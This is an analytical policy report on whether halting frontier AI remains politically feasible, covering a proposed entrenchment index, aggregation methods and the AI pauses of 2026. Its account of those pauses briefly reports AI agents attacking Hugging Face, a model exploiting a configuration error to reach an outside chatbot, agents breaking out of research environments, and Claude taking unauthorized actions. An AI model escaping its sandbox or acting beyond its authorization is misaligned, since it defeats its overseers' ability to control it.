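Xi said in Shenzhen that the two countries should cooperate on AI, keep it "under human control" and guard against safety risks, according to CNA. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, citing a Fox News account, reports that Trump said both leaders wanted regulations. Trump's description of Xi's view is secondhand, and Trump also opposes anything that would "stifle" the technology. Supporting regulation is also a much weaker position than supporting a halt.

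The clearest evidence against a halt by both countries comes from prominent Chinese experts. On November 30, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI published essays urging more caution in developing AI. At a forum in Hong Kong that week, several Chinese specialists rejected slowing down, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Gao Wen, who sits on a national AI advisory committee, said development mattered above all. Gong Ke, who runs a research institute on AI strategy, said scientific evidence and market conditions should set the pace, not appeals from powerful people with interests at stake.

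The same experts supported some controls, however. Gong wanted AI to have safety standards and mandatory incident reports, as civil aviation does. Gao would restrict systems that could exceed the limits of their design or change their goals on their own. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the forum, said that AI had already begun to help improve itself, but he preferred continuous monitoring to a slowdown. They were speaking as advisers at a conference, not for the government, though Gao's position makes it unlikely that his views were far from official thinking.

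Gao proposes restricting systems based on what they can do, whereas a training halt restricts training runs based on their size, before anyone knows what the resulting systems can do. Someone who trusts tests to find dangerous abilities in time does not need a cap on size.

A duty to test models before release could be a step between the two positions. Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article for the Chinese outlet Caixin, proposes that the US-China AI dialogue turn next to what developers must do before releasing a system. Such a duty would not stop anyone from training a larger model, but both governments would have to decide which test results should block a release. A Chinese answer would be better evidence of Beijing's willingness to accept limits than any adoption figure.

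China's foreign ministry is willing to continue talks with Washington but says the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump's hostility to global regulation makes a UN agreement unlikely while he is in office. An agreement between China and the United States would avoid that obstacle but give other governments less say in rules they would also have to follow.

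## Combining the indicators into one index

The indicators so far are measured in different units, including shares of GDP, percentages of firms, contract values and counts of lobbyists, so they can't be added directly. A composite index converts them to a common scale, weights each one and combines them into a single score. Legislators and journalists remember one score more easily than nine tables. But a single score can hide the obstacle that would prevent a halt, and whoever builds the index can choose weights that suit a cause.

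The standard guide to building a composite index is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Of its ten steps, the most important here are defining the concept, selecting the data, filling gaps, scaling, weighting, combining and testing. The OECD compares composite indexes to mathematical models, which should be judged by how well they serve their purpose. Bank regulators have used a composite index for a similar purpose for more than a decade.

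### How regulators score banks

Regulators use a formula to identify banks so large and entangled that their failure would damage the world economy. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*, part of the international rules on bank capital, sets out the formula. It covers five categories, each worth 20% of the score. The last column shows an invented bank.

| Category | What it counts | Invented bank's score |
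|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | 300 |
| Cross-border activity | Claims and liabilities abroad | 300 |
| Interconnectedness | Lending to and borrowing from financial firms, securities issued | 300 |
| Substitutability | Assets held for clients, payments, underwriting, trading volume | 900, capped at 500 |
| Complexity | Derivatives, hard-to-value assets, securities held for trading | 100 |

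For each of the 13 indicators, regulators divide the bank's amount by the total for a sample of the world's largest banks and multiply by 10,000. A bank with 3% of total exposures scores 300 for size. They average the indicators within each category, giving two of the four substitutability indicators half weight, and then average the five categories. The invented bank's overall score is 300.

A bank that scores 130 or more must hold extra capital, and the requirement rises with every further 100 points. Without the cap, the invented bank would score 380 and its extra requirement would be 2% instead of 1.5%. The Basel Committee introduced the cap after finding in 2013 that substitutability affected some banks' scores more than intended.

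The results are stable. The 2026 list has 29 banks, as the 2025 list did, and only BNP Paribas and MUFG changed level (Gandel, 2026, *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises*).

### What carries over to AI

The Basel formula measures how much damage a bank's failure would do and leaves out how likely the bank is to fail. An AI index should similarly measure how much harm a halt would do and who could resist it, but not whether a government is likely to want one.

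Giving each category equal weight, however many indicators it contains, also suits this index. There is plenty of good data on AI investment and almost none on critical infrastructure, so an index that weighted every indicator equally would mostly measure investment.

Under the committee's rules, supervisors can override the formula only in exceptional cases and with documented evidence. Because a home supervisor might want to protect its bank, it needs a stronger case to lower the bank's requirement than to raise it. For AI, both the companies and the campaigners for a halt gain from a high score, so a tracker should require more evidence for adjustments that raise the score than for those that lower it.

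An AI index needs fixed reference points, so it cannot use Basel's method of scaling. Basel scores each bank by its share of the sample's total, so no score would change if every bank doubled in size. This works for comparing banks in one year but not for tracking one country over time, because a country scored on its own would always get the maximum. The Basel Committee also notes that correcting one bank's data changes the score of every bank in the sample.

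Basel's measure of substitutability doesn't carry over either. It uses a bank's market share to indicate how hard the bank would be to replace, but a full shutdown of frontier AI would remove every supplier at once. The bank formula also has no category for blocking power.

Banks have also learned to manage their scores. According to Finadium, which covers securities finance, the committee proposed replacing year-end figures with averages over the year because some banks were shrinking their positions around the reporting date. AI companies can similarly choose which month's revenue to scale up into an annual run rate. Quarterly averages would make an AI index harder to manipulate and keep a one-day fall in Nvidia's share price from moving it much.

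### A framework without a total and one that multiplies

Two published frameworks for AI take opposite approaches to combining indicators. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose indicators of how well a country could withstand harm from advanced AI, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. They sort them into three groups:

- **Vulnerability** covers background conditions, such as reliance on digital services.
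- **Coping capacity** covers the ability to respond straight after a shock, such as emergency services and medical stockpiles.
- **Adaptive capacity** covers longer-term measures, such as training and security standards.

The paper tries the framework on Australia using public data and does not attempt a total score. The main difficulty was judging whether Australia's results were good enough without an ideal level or other countries' scores as a baseline. The paper also notes that resilience researchers struggle to weight indicators when there are few past shocks to learn from. That problem is worse for a halt, because one has never happened.

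The framework measures the harm AI might do, so it cannot serve unchanged as an index of entrenchment. But its second group would be useful if we treated a full shutdown of AI as the shock. A hospital that has rehearsed working without AI has coping capacity in this sense, and most indicators miss this part of C, the immediate cost of a halt.

Nogay, whose autonomy index appeared earlier, multiplies three scores from 0 to 1 to get his Infrastructure Coupling Coefficient. The scores measure how far AI has penetrated energy infrastructure, how much it depends on data infrastructure and how deeply it is embedded in physical systems. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an average of 0.63 but a product of only 0.08.

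Multiplying the parts makes sense when the absence of one cancels the others, which isn't always true here. A payment system has little physical embedding, so it would get a low coefficient, yet a country could not manage for long without payments. The product also shrinks as parts are added. Three parts at 0.5 give 0.125 and five give about 0.03, even though the system is no less coupled. Taking the geometric mean, which is the cube root of a three-part product or the fifth root of a five-part one, removes this effect.

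Nogay then multiplies the coefficient by the autonomy index. Finance has the higher autonomy score, but smart grids have the higher product, 0.49 against 0.40. Because his values are illustrative, the example shows only how much the combining rule can matter.

Multiplication is clearly justified for estimating the cost of a full shutdown. The loss is the output that depends on AI, times the share of it that stops, times the length of the stoppage. In the earlier example of two economies, $100 billion × ½ × ½ a year gave $25 billion. The units work out, and if any factor is zero, the loss is zero. Nobody has the data to do this for a real economy, so an index has to use rougher indicators.

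### Concept, selection and gaps

Builders of an index should define the concept before choosing data, because otherwise they tend to define it as whatever the available data measure. In this example, the concept is the strength of the economic and political obstacles to a full shutdown of frontier AI in the United States. Four figures from earlier sections are relevant to it.

| Input | Value | Scale | Score |
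|---|---|---|---|
| AI investment inside the country | 0.8% of GDP, early 2026 | Telecom peak of 1.2%, or housing peak of 6.6% | 0.67 or 0.12 |
| Firms using AI | 22%, July 2026 | 0 to 100% | 0.22 |
| AI-linked share of the stock market | About 40%, summer 2026 | 0 to 100% | 0.40 |
| AI lobbyists as a share of federal lobbyists | 26%, 2025 | 0 to 100% | 0.26 |

The first two inputs measure size, the third incidence and the fourth blocking power. All four are imperfect. For instance, the lobbyists include people who want more regulation, and many of the firms use kinds of AI that would survive a shutdown.

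Nothing in the table measures replaceability or speed, because nobody publishes how well essential services would cope without frontier models. Filling these gaps with the average of the other values, a common remedy for missing data, would leave the index unchanged but make it look more complete.

It would also be unsafe, because such remedies usually assume that whether a value is missing has nothing to do with what the value is. The OECD gives the example of rich people, who are less likely to report their income. Operators with no working fallback may likewise be the least willing to say so. It is safer to calculate the index twice, with the missing score set to 0 and then to 1. The four known scores average 0.39 with the telecom ceiling, so the index across all five lies between 0.31 and 0.51.

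### Scaling

Scaling turns each raw value into a score. The handbook describes several methods, but the most familiar ones work badly for a single country over time. Min-max scaling sets the lowest value on record to 0 and the highest to 1. If AI investment rises every year, the latest year always scores 1, whether investment is 0.8% of GDP or 8%. The z-score measures how many standard deviations a value is from the average, so every new figure changes the average and the past scores with it.

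Dividing by a fixed reference point avoids both problems, but the score then depends on which reference point is chosen. Investment of 0.8% of GDP scores 0.67 against the telecom peak and 0.12 against the housing peak. The 2020 lockdowns suggest that neither peak marks a level at which governments lose the ability to act.

The score also depends on whether AI investment is compared with a past boom's peak or with its rise. Epoch AI counts only computer spending above trend, so its 0.8% of GDP is closer to a boom's rise than to its total level. Slok reports rises of 2.2 points of GDP for housing and 0.4 for telecoms, so AI investment would score 0.36 against housing and 2.0 against telecoms.

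Since a score can reach 2.0, the index needs a rule on whether to cap scores at 1. With a cap, the index would stop registering growth in investment once investment reached the ceiling. In Slok's worldwide series, capex by the large cloud firms was 0.3% of GDP in 2019, 0.6% in 2023 and 1.4% in 2025, and he reports a forecast of 3.1% for 2027. Against the telecom peak, the capped scores would be 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 1, so investment could more than double after 2025 without moving the index. Without a cap, the 2027 score would be 2.6 and investment would dominate the index. Against the housing peak, the scores range from 0.05 to 0.47, so a cap would not matter yet.

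Ceilings also act as hidden weights. With equal weights and the telecom ceiling, an increase in investment of 0.1% of GDP raises the average as much as an 8.3-percentage-point increase in the share of firms adopting AI. With the housing ceiling, it raises the average only as much as a 1.5-point increase in that share. Someone who wants a higher score can therefore leave the weights equal, which looks neutral, and choose a lower ceiling.

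### Weights and double counting

The OECD calls weights "essentially value judgements", and this applies to equal weights too. It recalculated a United Nations index of countries' technological achievement with five weighting methods. Finland came first every time, once in a tie, while South Korea ranked anywhere from second to sixth and Norway from fifth to sixteenth. Norway's rank therefore depends mostly on the weighting method, whereas Finland's top rank holds under all five.

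Statistical techniques can derive weights from how indicators move together, but this doesn't measure how much each one matters to a halt. Weighting by data quality would favor investment over critical infrastructure for the reason already given. It is more defensible to ask experts, giving each one 100 points to divide among the inputs and publishing the spread as well as the average. The OECD warns that this method becomes unreliable above about ten or twelve indicators, and that experts may give points to whatever worries them most at the time.

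Double counting is the larger danger for an AI index. Capex, AI share prices and AI debt tend to rise and fall together because investors' optimism drives all three. If an index gave equal weight to these three indicators plus adoption and lobbying, it might seem to cover five obstacles, but 60% of its weight would be on the investment boom.

Deleting two of the three would go too far. The handbook gives the example of an index of countries' readiness for online business, in which the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88. Whether to keep both depends on whether they measure different aspects of the subject. A halt would hurt builders through lost investment, households through share prices and lenders through bad debt, and these groups could resist it in different ways.

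It is better to group investment and market exposure so that they share one category's weight. In the worked example, the two average 0.53 with the telecom ceiling. Averaging that with adoption and lobbyists gives 0.34, compared with 0.39 when all four inputs count equally. Times when the grouped series diverge are also worth watching for, as in autumn 2026, when Meta raised its capex plan while AI shares were falling.

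### Average, geometric mean or maximum

The choice of combining rule depends on whether a weak obstacle can make up for a strong one, as an arithmetic mean allows. The OECD gives the example of two countries, one scoring 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators and the other scoring 6 on each. Both average 6, though life in them would be very different.

A geometric mean multiplies the n scores and takes the nth root, here the fourth. It gives the first country 2.14 and the second 6, because it pulls the result toward the low scores. A maximum uses only the highest score.

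The next table compares the United States with an invented Country B, where AI investment is 0.4% of GDP, 38% of firms use AI, AI accounts for 36% of the stock market and 38% of lobbyists work on AI. Country B's scores are more even than the American ones.

| Rule | US, telecom ceiling | Country B, telecom ceiling | US, housing ceiling | Country B, housing ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
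| Geometric mean | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Maximum | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Geometric mean of ease, reversed | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

The United States ranks as the harder place for a shutdown in four of the eight comparisons and Country B in the other four, although all eight use the same raw data.

Switching the ceiling reverses the ranking under the arithmetic mean, but it cannot do so under the geometric mean if the scores are uncapped, because a different ceiling multiplies every country's total by the same factor. This is an advantage of the geometric mean when there is no good reason to prefer one ceiling.

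But the geometric mean is unsuitable for obstacles, because one low score makes a shutdown look easy. Suppose the score for lobbyists fell to 0.01 because AI companies had stopped lobbying and relied on the Pentagon to defend them. The American geometric mean would drop from 0.35 to 0.16, even if the military could block a shutdown by itself. The geometric mean suits things that all have to be present, such as health, schooling and income in a measure of human development, where a country should not be able to offset a collapse in one with a surplus of another.

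Subtracting each obstacle's score from 1 fixes this by measuring how easy the obstacle is to overcome. An obstacle that scores 0.67 has an ease score of 0.33. The last row of the table is 1 minus the geometric mean of the four ease scores. This pulls the index toward the strongest obstacle, and if any obstacle reaches 1, so does the index.

Taking the maximum goes further and treats any single obstacle as enough to block a halt. This is right if one group has a veto. It also suits combining the national scores for a joint halt by the United States and China, since the less willing country decides whether the halt happens. Within one country, however, one bad number can set the whole index. In the example, the index depends on the ceiling chosen for investment.

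Averages can also mislead when an indicator is dropped. A full shutdown includes everything a training halt does, so a training halt can't be harder. Adoption is barely an obstacle to a training halt, which leaves existing models running. But removing adoption from the American index raises the arithmetic mean from 0.39 to 0.44, which would wrongly imply that a training halt is harder. The mistake comes from dividing by three instead of four. Keeping adoption in the index with a score of 0 gives 0.33. The maximum is 0.67 either way, while an ordinary geometric mean would be zero if adoption were scored 0.

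An arithmetic mean is probably the best default for a published index because readers can check it by hand. Publishing the reversed geometric mean beside it would show whether several weak obstacles are masking a strong one.

### Comparing dates

Between 2022 or 2023 and 2025, the cloud firms' capex as a share of GDP, business adoption of AI as measured by the Census Bureau's old question, and AI lobbyists' share of all lobbyists all more than doubled. Any sensible index of these inputs would have risen whatever its weights or combining rule, so its direction is far more certain than its level.

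The autumn of 2026 is harder to assess. Adoption rose from 22% in July to 24.6% in early October, and then the stock market fell by more than 10%. AI-linked shares would still make up 40% of the market if they had fallen in line with the rest, or 33% (30 out of 90) if they had accounted for the whole of a 10% fall. Nobody has published the actual share.

Suppose it was 36% and the other two inputs stayed the same. With the telecom ceiling, the arithmetic mean falls from 0.387 to 0.383, the geometric mean rises from 0.351 to 0.352 and the maximum doesn't change. This is best read as no measurable change. But a tracker that rounded the arithmetic mean to two decimals would report a drop from 0.39 to 0.38, and a headline writer could conclude that the window was opening again.

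Revised definitions can move the index much more than real events do. When the Census Bureau reworded its AI question in late 2025, reported adoption jumped by enough to have added 0.018 to the four-input average, several times the change just described.

The index therefore needs the same break as the survey, with no line joining the two parts on the chart. When a source revises old figures or the tracker changes its list of AI-linked firms, the tracker should recalculate every past score and keep the earlier versions, so that readers can tell new information from a new method. Basel reviews its method every three years, and a fixed timetable like this makes it harder to change the rules just after an inconvenient result.

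### Publishing a range

A single score hides all of these choices. The handbook recommends uncertainty analysis, which measures how much the result changes when the builder's choices vary, and sensitivity analysis, which identifies the choices that change it most.

A simple version needs only a spreadsheet. Take the arithmetic mean of five inputs, with critical infrastructure as the unknown fifth, and calculate it with both investment ceilings:

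| | Infrastructure scores 0 | Infrastructure scores 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Housing ceiling | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Telecom ceiling | 0.31 | 0.51 |

The published result would be a range of 0.20 to 0.51. The unknown infrastructure score accounts for 0.20 of its width and the choice of ceiling for 0.11. Better data on fallbacks would therefore narrow the range more than settling the argument about telecoms and housing.

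A fuller sensitivity test draws the weights, ceilings and missing values at random, recalculates the index thousands of times and reports the middle 90% of the results. It can also report how often the latest quarter scores higher than the one before. A rise that appears in 98% of runs is robust, but if it appears in only 55%, the tracker should report no clear change. These percentages show how the index responds to the builder's choices, not the probability that a halt has become harder. They also depend on the ranges used for the random draws, which the tracker should publish.

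The range should always appear next to the component scores. The OECD suggests charts that break an index into its parts so that readers can see what drives it. The parts are more useful than the total to a government planning a halt, which could respond to high market exposure by guaranteeing debts and to high infrastructure dependence by paying for fallbacks. An overall score of 0.4 would not show which problem to address. Whether any particular score should trigger action is a separate decision.

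### A template for the inputs

The lags in this template are typical ones, and they lengthen when a company or agency publishes late.

| Input | Source | Frequency | Usual lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI investment | Bureau of Economic Analysis for computers, Census Bureau for data-center construction, company filings for networking | Quarterly | One to two months |
| Developers' revenue | Filings of listed developers, press reports for others | Quarterly | About six weeks |
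| Business adoption | Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey | Every two weeks | About two weeks |
| AI-linked share of the stock market | Share prices, with share counts from filings | Daily | One day |
| Households' stock wealth | Federal Reserve's Financial Accounts | Quarterly | Over two months |
| AI debt outstanding | Company filings, with private loans mostly missing | Quarterly | About six weeks |
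| Lobbying | Reports to Congress | Quarterly | 20 days |
| Defense obligations | Federal contract databases | Continuous | Up to three months |
| Infrastructure fallbacks | Reports from utilities, results of outage drills | Twice a year at best | No usable data yet |
| Chinese companies' capex | Accounts of Alibaba and Tencent, estimates for ByteDance | Quarterly | Six to eight weeks |

The networking part of AI investment is the hardest to reproduce because Epoch AI relies partly on market research for it, but it is small. Epoch AI put the world market for data-center Ethernet switches, the main component, at about $36 billion a year in late 2025, which makes the American part roughly 0.08% of GDP. If that figure were off by half, the investment score would change by only about 0.03 with the telecom ceiling.

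An index published on any day mixes inputs from different dates. In late November 2026, for example, share prices already reflected the market's fall, but household wealth figures did not. A tracker can use the latest value of each input as long as it prints that value's date beside it. It should also recalculate the index once all of a quarter's inputs have arrived, and use only these complete quarters for comparisons over time.

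## Deciding when stopping has become politically infeasible

Nobody can say what score on an index of AI entrenchment would mean that a halt is politically infeasible, because no government has tried to halt frontier AI at any score. Lenders can identify risky credit scores because they have records of thousands of borrowers who repaid or defaulted, but there are no comparable records of successful and failed halts. A rise in the index from 0.4 to 0.6 would show that the obstacles had grown, but not whether a determined government could still overcome them.

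Single indicators have the same problem, since governments in 2020 accepted losses that their past behavior suggested they would refuse. Political infeasibility also can't yet be tested, because it concerns what would happen if leaders judged the danger serious, and most don't.

### A deadline nobody can see

Barnett argues that governments may recognize a point of no return only after passing it. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and nobody knows what a model will be able to do until it has been trained. He therefore advises governments to act early instead of waiting for signals.

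This argument works better for technology than for politics. Its examples concern chips and models, where some changes are permanent, but a political window can close and later reopen. The closure becomes permanent only if something irreversible happens in the meantime, such as the release of a catastrophically dangerous model's weights.

Critics can object that if no one can see the deadline, the argument for acting before it applies at any time. It would have supported a halt in 2016 and will support one every year from now on. It could equally support giving up, because the deadline may already have passed.

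How likely the window must be to close before action is justified depends on what the action costs. Suppose there is a 10% chance that governments will one day need a halt, that a halt would then prevent $10 trillion of damage, and that the window has a 5% chance of closing this year. The expected loss is 10% × 5% × $10 trillion, or $50 billion. A $1 billion chip-tracking program would be worthwhile even if it removed only a tenth of that risk. If the chance of closing were 1%, the program would only break even. A halt in 2027 might cost 1.1% of GDP, or about $360 billion, so the risk of losing the option to halt later would not justify one. The danger from AI itself might justify a halt, but advocates have to argue that separately.

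Most of Barnett's own proposals are relatively undemanding and would not stop anyone from training a model. He would require new AI chips to report their location, steer small buyers toward renting computing power in the cloud, and make developers report their models' capabilities and any incidents.

The objection still has some force against people who say every year that the window is about to close. They could answer it by predicting something observable, such as that each new restriction on AI will be shorter or narrower than the last.

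### The stops of 2026

Real attempts to stop or restrict some AI activity can be used to test the indicators. Before the outcome of an attempt is known, the tracker's maintainers should record what they expect based on the latest figures. Afterward, they should record what stopped, for how long, what was given up and why the stop ended.

Most of the company pauses in 2026 affected reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. Anthropic's November delay affects pretraining, the initial stage.

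| Event | What stopped | How long | Known cost | Why it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks, and longer for the largest planned run | Research delays; monitoring that uses about 20% as much computing as the work it checks | Better isolation and monitoring |
| Anthropic, August | Some higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks | No published figure | The company's own decision |
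| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | Heavy computing for security tests | Repairs, and no internet access during training |
| Texas, August | Grid studies and connections for large data centers | Nearly four months by November 28 | Delays to a 474-gigawatt queue, much of it speculative | No public sign that it has ended |
| Texas, September | Environmental permits for data centers | Under eight weeks | Delayed projects | Officials had collected the information they wanted |
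| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of the next model, and general release of new frontier models | At least six weeks for pretraining | Lost time against rivals | Continues, with a decision due in January |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the company's account of its first pause, which followed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The September pause began after a model in training used a configuration error to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found flaws that let them do so, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It fixed the flaws and restarted training on October 1. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the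 company will keep training models without internet access until it considers its safeguards adequate.

### What company pauses can show

The pauses show that a developer can stop some training for weeks while customers keep using its existing models. This doesn't always lower the developer's share price. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% when it announced its delay on November 30, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Other news may have moved the price, and the six-week delay is far shorter than the two-year pause in the Bayesian Investor forecast, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors would react to a halt.

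Company pauses are poor evidence about enforcement, because the company chooses when to stop, what to stop and when to resume. Nobody had to overcome lobbyists or win in court. Outsiders also can't easily check the result. OpenAI says it has patched safeguard flaws that METR and Redwood Research found in a separate review, but neither evaluator had verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

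*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) calls a power to stop that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". By that standard, OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that they can stop themselves, but nobody has shown that a government can stop their training. The closest case is the June order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It showed that Washington can act quickly under existing powers, but it concerned the use of two new models rather than training.

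The industry may also be able to sustain a joint pause for longer than individual companies' short pauses suggest. Dario Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay "substantial" because US developers seldom lead one another by more than a few months, or their Chinese rivals by more than a year. A halt that bound every US developer would remove the worry about losing ground to domestic rivals, and one that also bound China would remove the worry about Chinese rivals too.

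Calendar time can also be a misleading measure of how much progress a delay gives up. WPXI reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year ago. If so, a six-week delay now gives up about as much progress on those tasks as a 12-week delay would have then.

### Texas paused despite its size

Texas is a better test of political feasibility because a government imposed the pause. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican who had welcomed the industry, ordered an audit of data centers seeking grid connections. In response, the grid operator, ERCOT, the same day paused its first group study of large power users and its approvals for data centers of 75 megawatts or more to switch on, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*.

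The size of Texas's queue made a restriction more likely because it was part of the problem Abbott wanted to address, even though, judged by size, Texas looked like one of the last states that would impose one. The queue held more than 474 gigawatts of potential demand, about five times the grid's record peak and 2.6 times the data-center capacity that Van Nieuwerburgh expects developers to complete nationwide by 2032.

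The queue was also a poor measure of dependence. ERCOT excluded 373 projects, with 302 gigawatts of demand, from its group study, and the state's top utility regulator had said in June that much of the load would never arrive. The pause may also distort later data. Officials said it could affect ERCOT's long-term demand forecast, according to *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (Walton, 2026).

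Abbott added the halt on permits on September 21 with no fixed end date, according to National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting* (2026). His office let permits resume on November 13, ten days after he lost the election and almost four weeks before the audit findings were due. One of the first went to SpaceX for a $24 billion data center, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. The industry may have regained influence once the voting was over, or permits may have resumed because ERCOT had finished collecting information on community impacts, as officials said. The grid pause, which matters more to most projects, apparently stayed in place.

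Neither Texas pause stopped any training. Both relied on approvals that developers already needed, just as the June order relied on existing federal powers. No US agency has to approve a training run, so a government that wanted to halt training would first have to create a way to do so.

A tracker could therefore list the legal powers that officials could use at short notice. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from July 2026, would add to that list. It would require developers to keep a working way to switch off, slow or suspend what they have built, according to an article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

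### Reading refusals

If a president refuses a halt because they think the danger is small, the refusal doesn't show whether a worried president could get one. The tracker should therefore record the reason for each refusal.

In February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. This competitive pressure bears on whether stopping is feasible, because even a company worried about safety would face it, but a halt that also bound its rivals would remove it.

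Anthropic has since been more cautious than its policy requires. In mid-August it argued that it didn't need to slow down (The Next Web, *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*), but about two weeks later it disclosed that it had paused some training after Claude took unauthorized actions (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). In November it paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

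Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he wants to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capabilities unless safety improves too. Counting only his answer to the word "pause" would miss his support for a conditional pause.

In late September, President Trump said the country would not be "putting on brakes" and vowed never to "stifle" AI. His November understanding with Xi set no limit on development. This is good evidence that he doesn't want a halt. A statement that he feared the technology but couldn't act would be evidence that a halt is politically infeasible.

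On September 29, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an agreement on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. It is voluntary, so no official can use it to stop a training run. By November 30, Amodei, whose company had signed it, was calling for mandatory testing by government agencies or the organizations they license, which is a small move toward binding rules.

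### Alternatives to a fixed line

One alternative is to estimate how large a shock a halt would need. In the earlier inequality, a halt passes when D, the danger leaders perceive, exceeds C × R ÷ S. If C, the cost, is $400 billion, R is 2 and S is 1, D has to exceed $800 billion. If the cost rises to $500 billion and public support raises S to 1.25, the threshold is still $800 billion, so the window hasn't narrowed even though a halt has become more expensive.

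A panel could estimate D, which nobody can measure in dollars, by ranking possible incidents and choosing the mildest one that would be enough to bring about a halt. The panel could start from the Hugging Face attack, which helped produce a petition, a bill and several company pauses but no halt, so the shock needed in the summer of 2026 was larger than that. If the panel's choice later moved from a week-long blackout in one city to thousands of deaths, the window would have narrowed.

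Forecasting questions need to separate the chance of a shock from the chance of a halt in response. Suppose forecasters see a 10% chance of a deadly AI incident next year, a 21% chance of a training halt if one happens and a 1% chance if none does. The overall chance of a halt is 3%. A year later, they put the chance of an incident at 20% and the chance of a halt after one at only 15%, with the 1% figure unchanged. The overall chance has risen to 3.8%, although governments have become less able or less willing to respond. The figure to track is the chance of a halt after an incident, but forecasters rarely learn whether their estimate was right, because the incident usually doesn't happen.

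Surveys could ask legislators what would persuade them to vote for a training halt and what would stop them. The surveys should be anonymous and also ask how members think their colleagues would vote. If 45% would support a halt after a serious incident but the average member expects only 15% support, part of the obstacle is that members underestimate their colleagues' support. Many members would ignore the survey or leave it to their staff, so their votes on related bills and the bills they sponsor are a useful check on the results.

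**Tripwires** are levels fixed in advance that prompt a review when crossed. US stock exchanges, for example, stop trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day. Having the rule already in place means nobody has to invent one during a panic, and applying it doesn't require knowing what shares are worth. Crossing a tripwire for halting frontier AI should likewise start a review of whether stopping is still politically feasible, but shouldn't be taken as proof that it isn't.

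| Tripwire | Position in late 2026 | Question for the review |
|---|---|---|
| US AI investment passes 1.2% of GDP, the telecom peak | About 0.8% early in the year | Who would lose most in a halt, and could the government compensate them? |
| A government guarantees AI companies' debt | The White House rejected this in 2025 | Would the guarantee make officials more protective of the industry? |
| An essential service depends on a frontier model without a tested fallback | No usable data | How long would a replacement take? |
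| Someone releases a catastrophically dangerous model's weights | No known case | Would a training halt still help? |
| A government orders a developer to stop a training run | No known case | Did the order last, and who fought it? |

### Two ways to be wrong

If a tracker shows the window as closed while a halt is still possible, governments might stop preparing, and campaigners might give up on something they could have won. If it still shows the window as open after it has closed, developers and officials might continue to take risks because they expect to be able to stop at the last moment.

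No single cutoff protects against both giving up on a halt too early and relying on one that is no longer feasible, but governments can use a different cutoff for each decision. They should stop preparing for a halt only if there is strong evidence that it is no longer feasible, while reasonable doubt is enough reason not to depend on one. For example, if a panel thinks there is a 60% chance that a halt is still feasible, governments should continue inexpensive preparations such as chip tracking, but nobody should rely on a halt as their safety plan, because there is a 40% chance that it won't be available.

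Publishing a reading can also change the situation it describes. Declaring the window shut gives legislators an excuse not to try for a halt. A warning that the window is closing might rally supporters of a halt but also encourage companies to build faster. Barnett notes that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand, which would make a later halt harder to enforce. If a tracker announced that AI would be too big to stop at 2% of GDP, companies would have a target to grow toward. Publishing ranges and reasons on a fixed schedule would reduce these effects but not remove them.

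### A quarterly procedure

Some data arrive as late as three months after a quarter ends, so a judgment on the last quarter of 2026 would appear around the end of March 2027.

1. **Fix the data.** Record the index as a range, with its components and their dates, and don't change the method that quarter.
2. **Log the events.** Add every new stop, refusal and resumption, and compare each with what the previous reading implied.
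3. **Check the tripwires.** Hold a review for any that someone has crossed.
4. **Ask a panel.** Include opponents of a halt as well as supporters. Before any discussion, each member estimates the chance that a halt would pass and last a year if the country's leaders judged the danger serious. They do this separately for a training halt and a full shutdown, and for the United States and China.
5. **Apply fixed labels.** For example, a median above 50% could mean "open" and one below 10% for two quarters in a row "shut", with "doubtful" for everything else. These cutoffs are conventions for describing the panel's opinion, so they don't mark a real point of no return.
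6. **Publish the disagreement.** Give the spread of estimates, the main reasons behind them and the evidence that would change the label.

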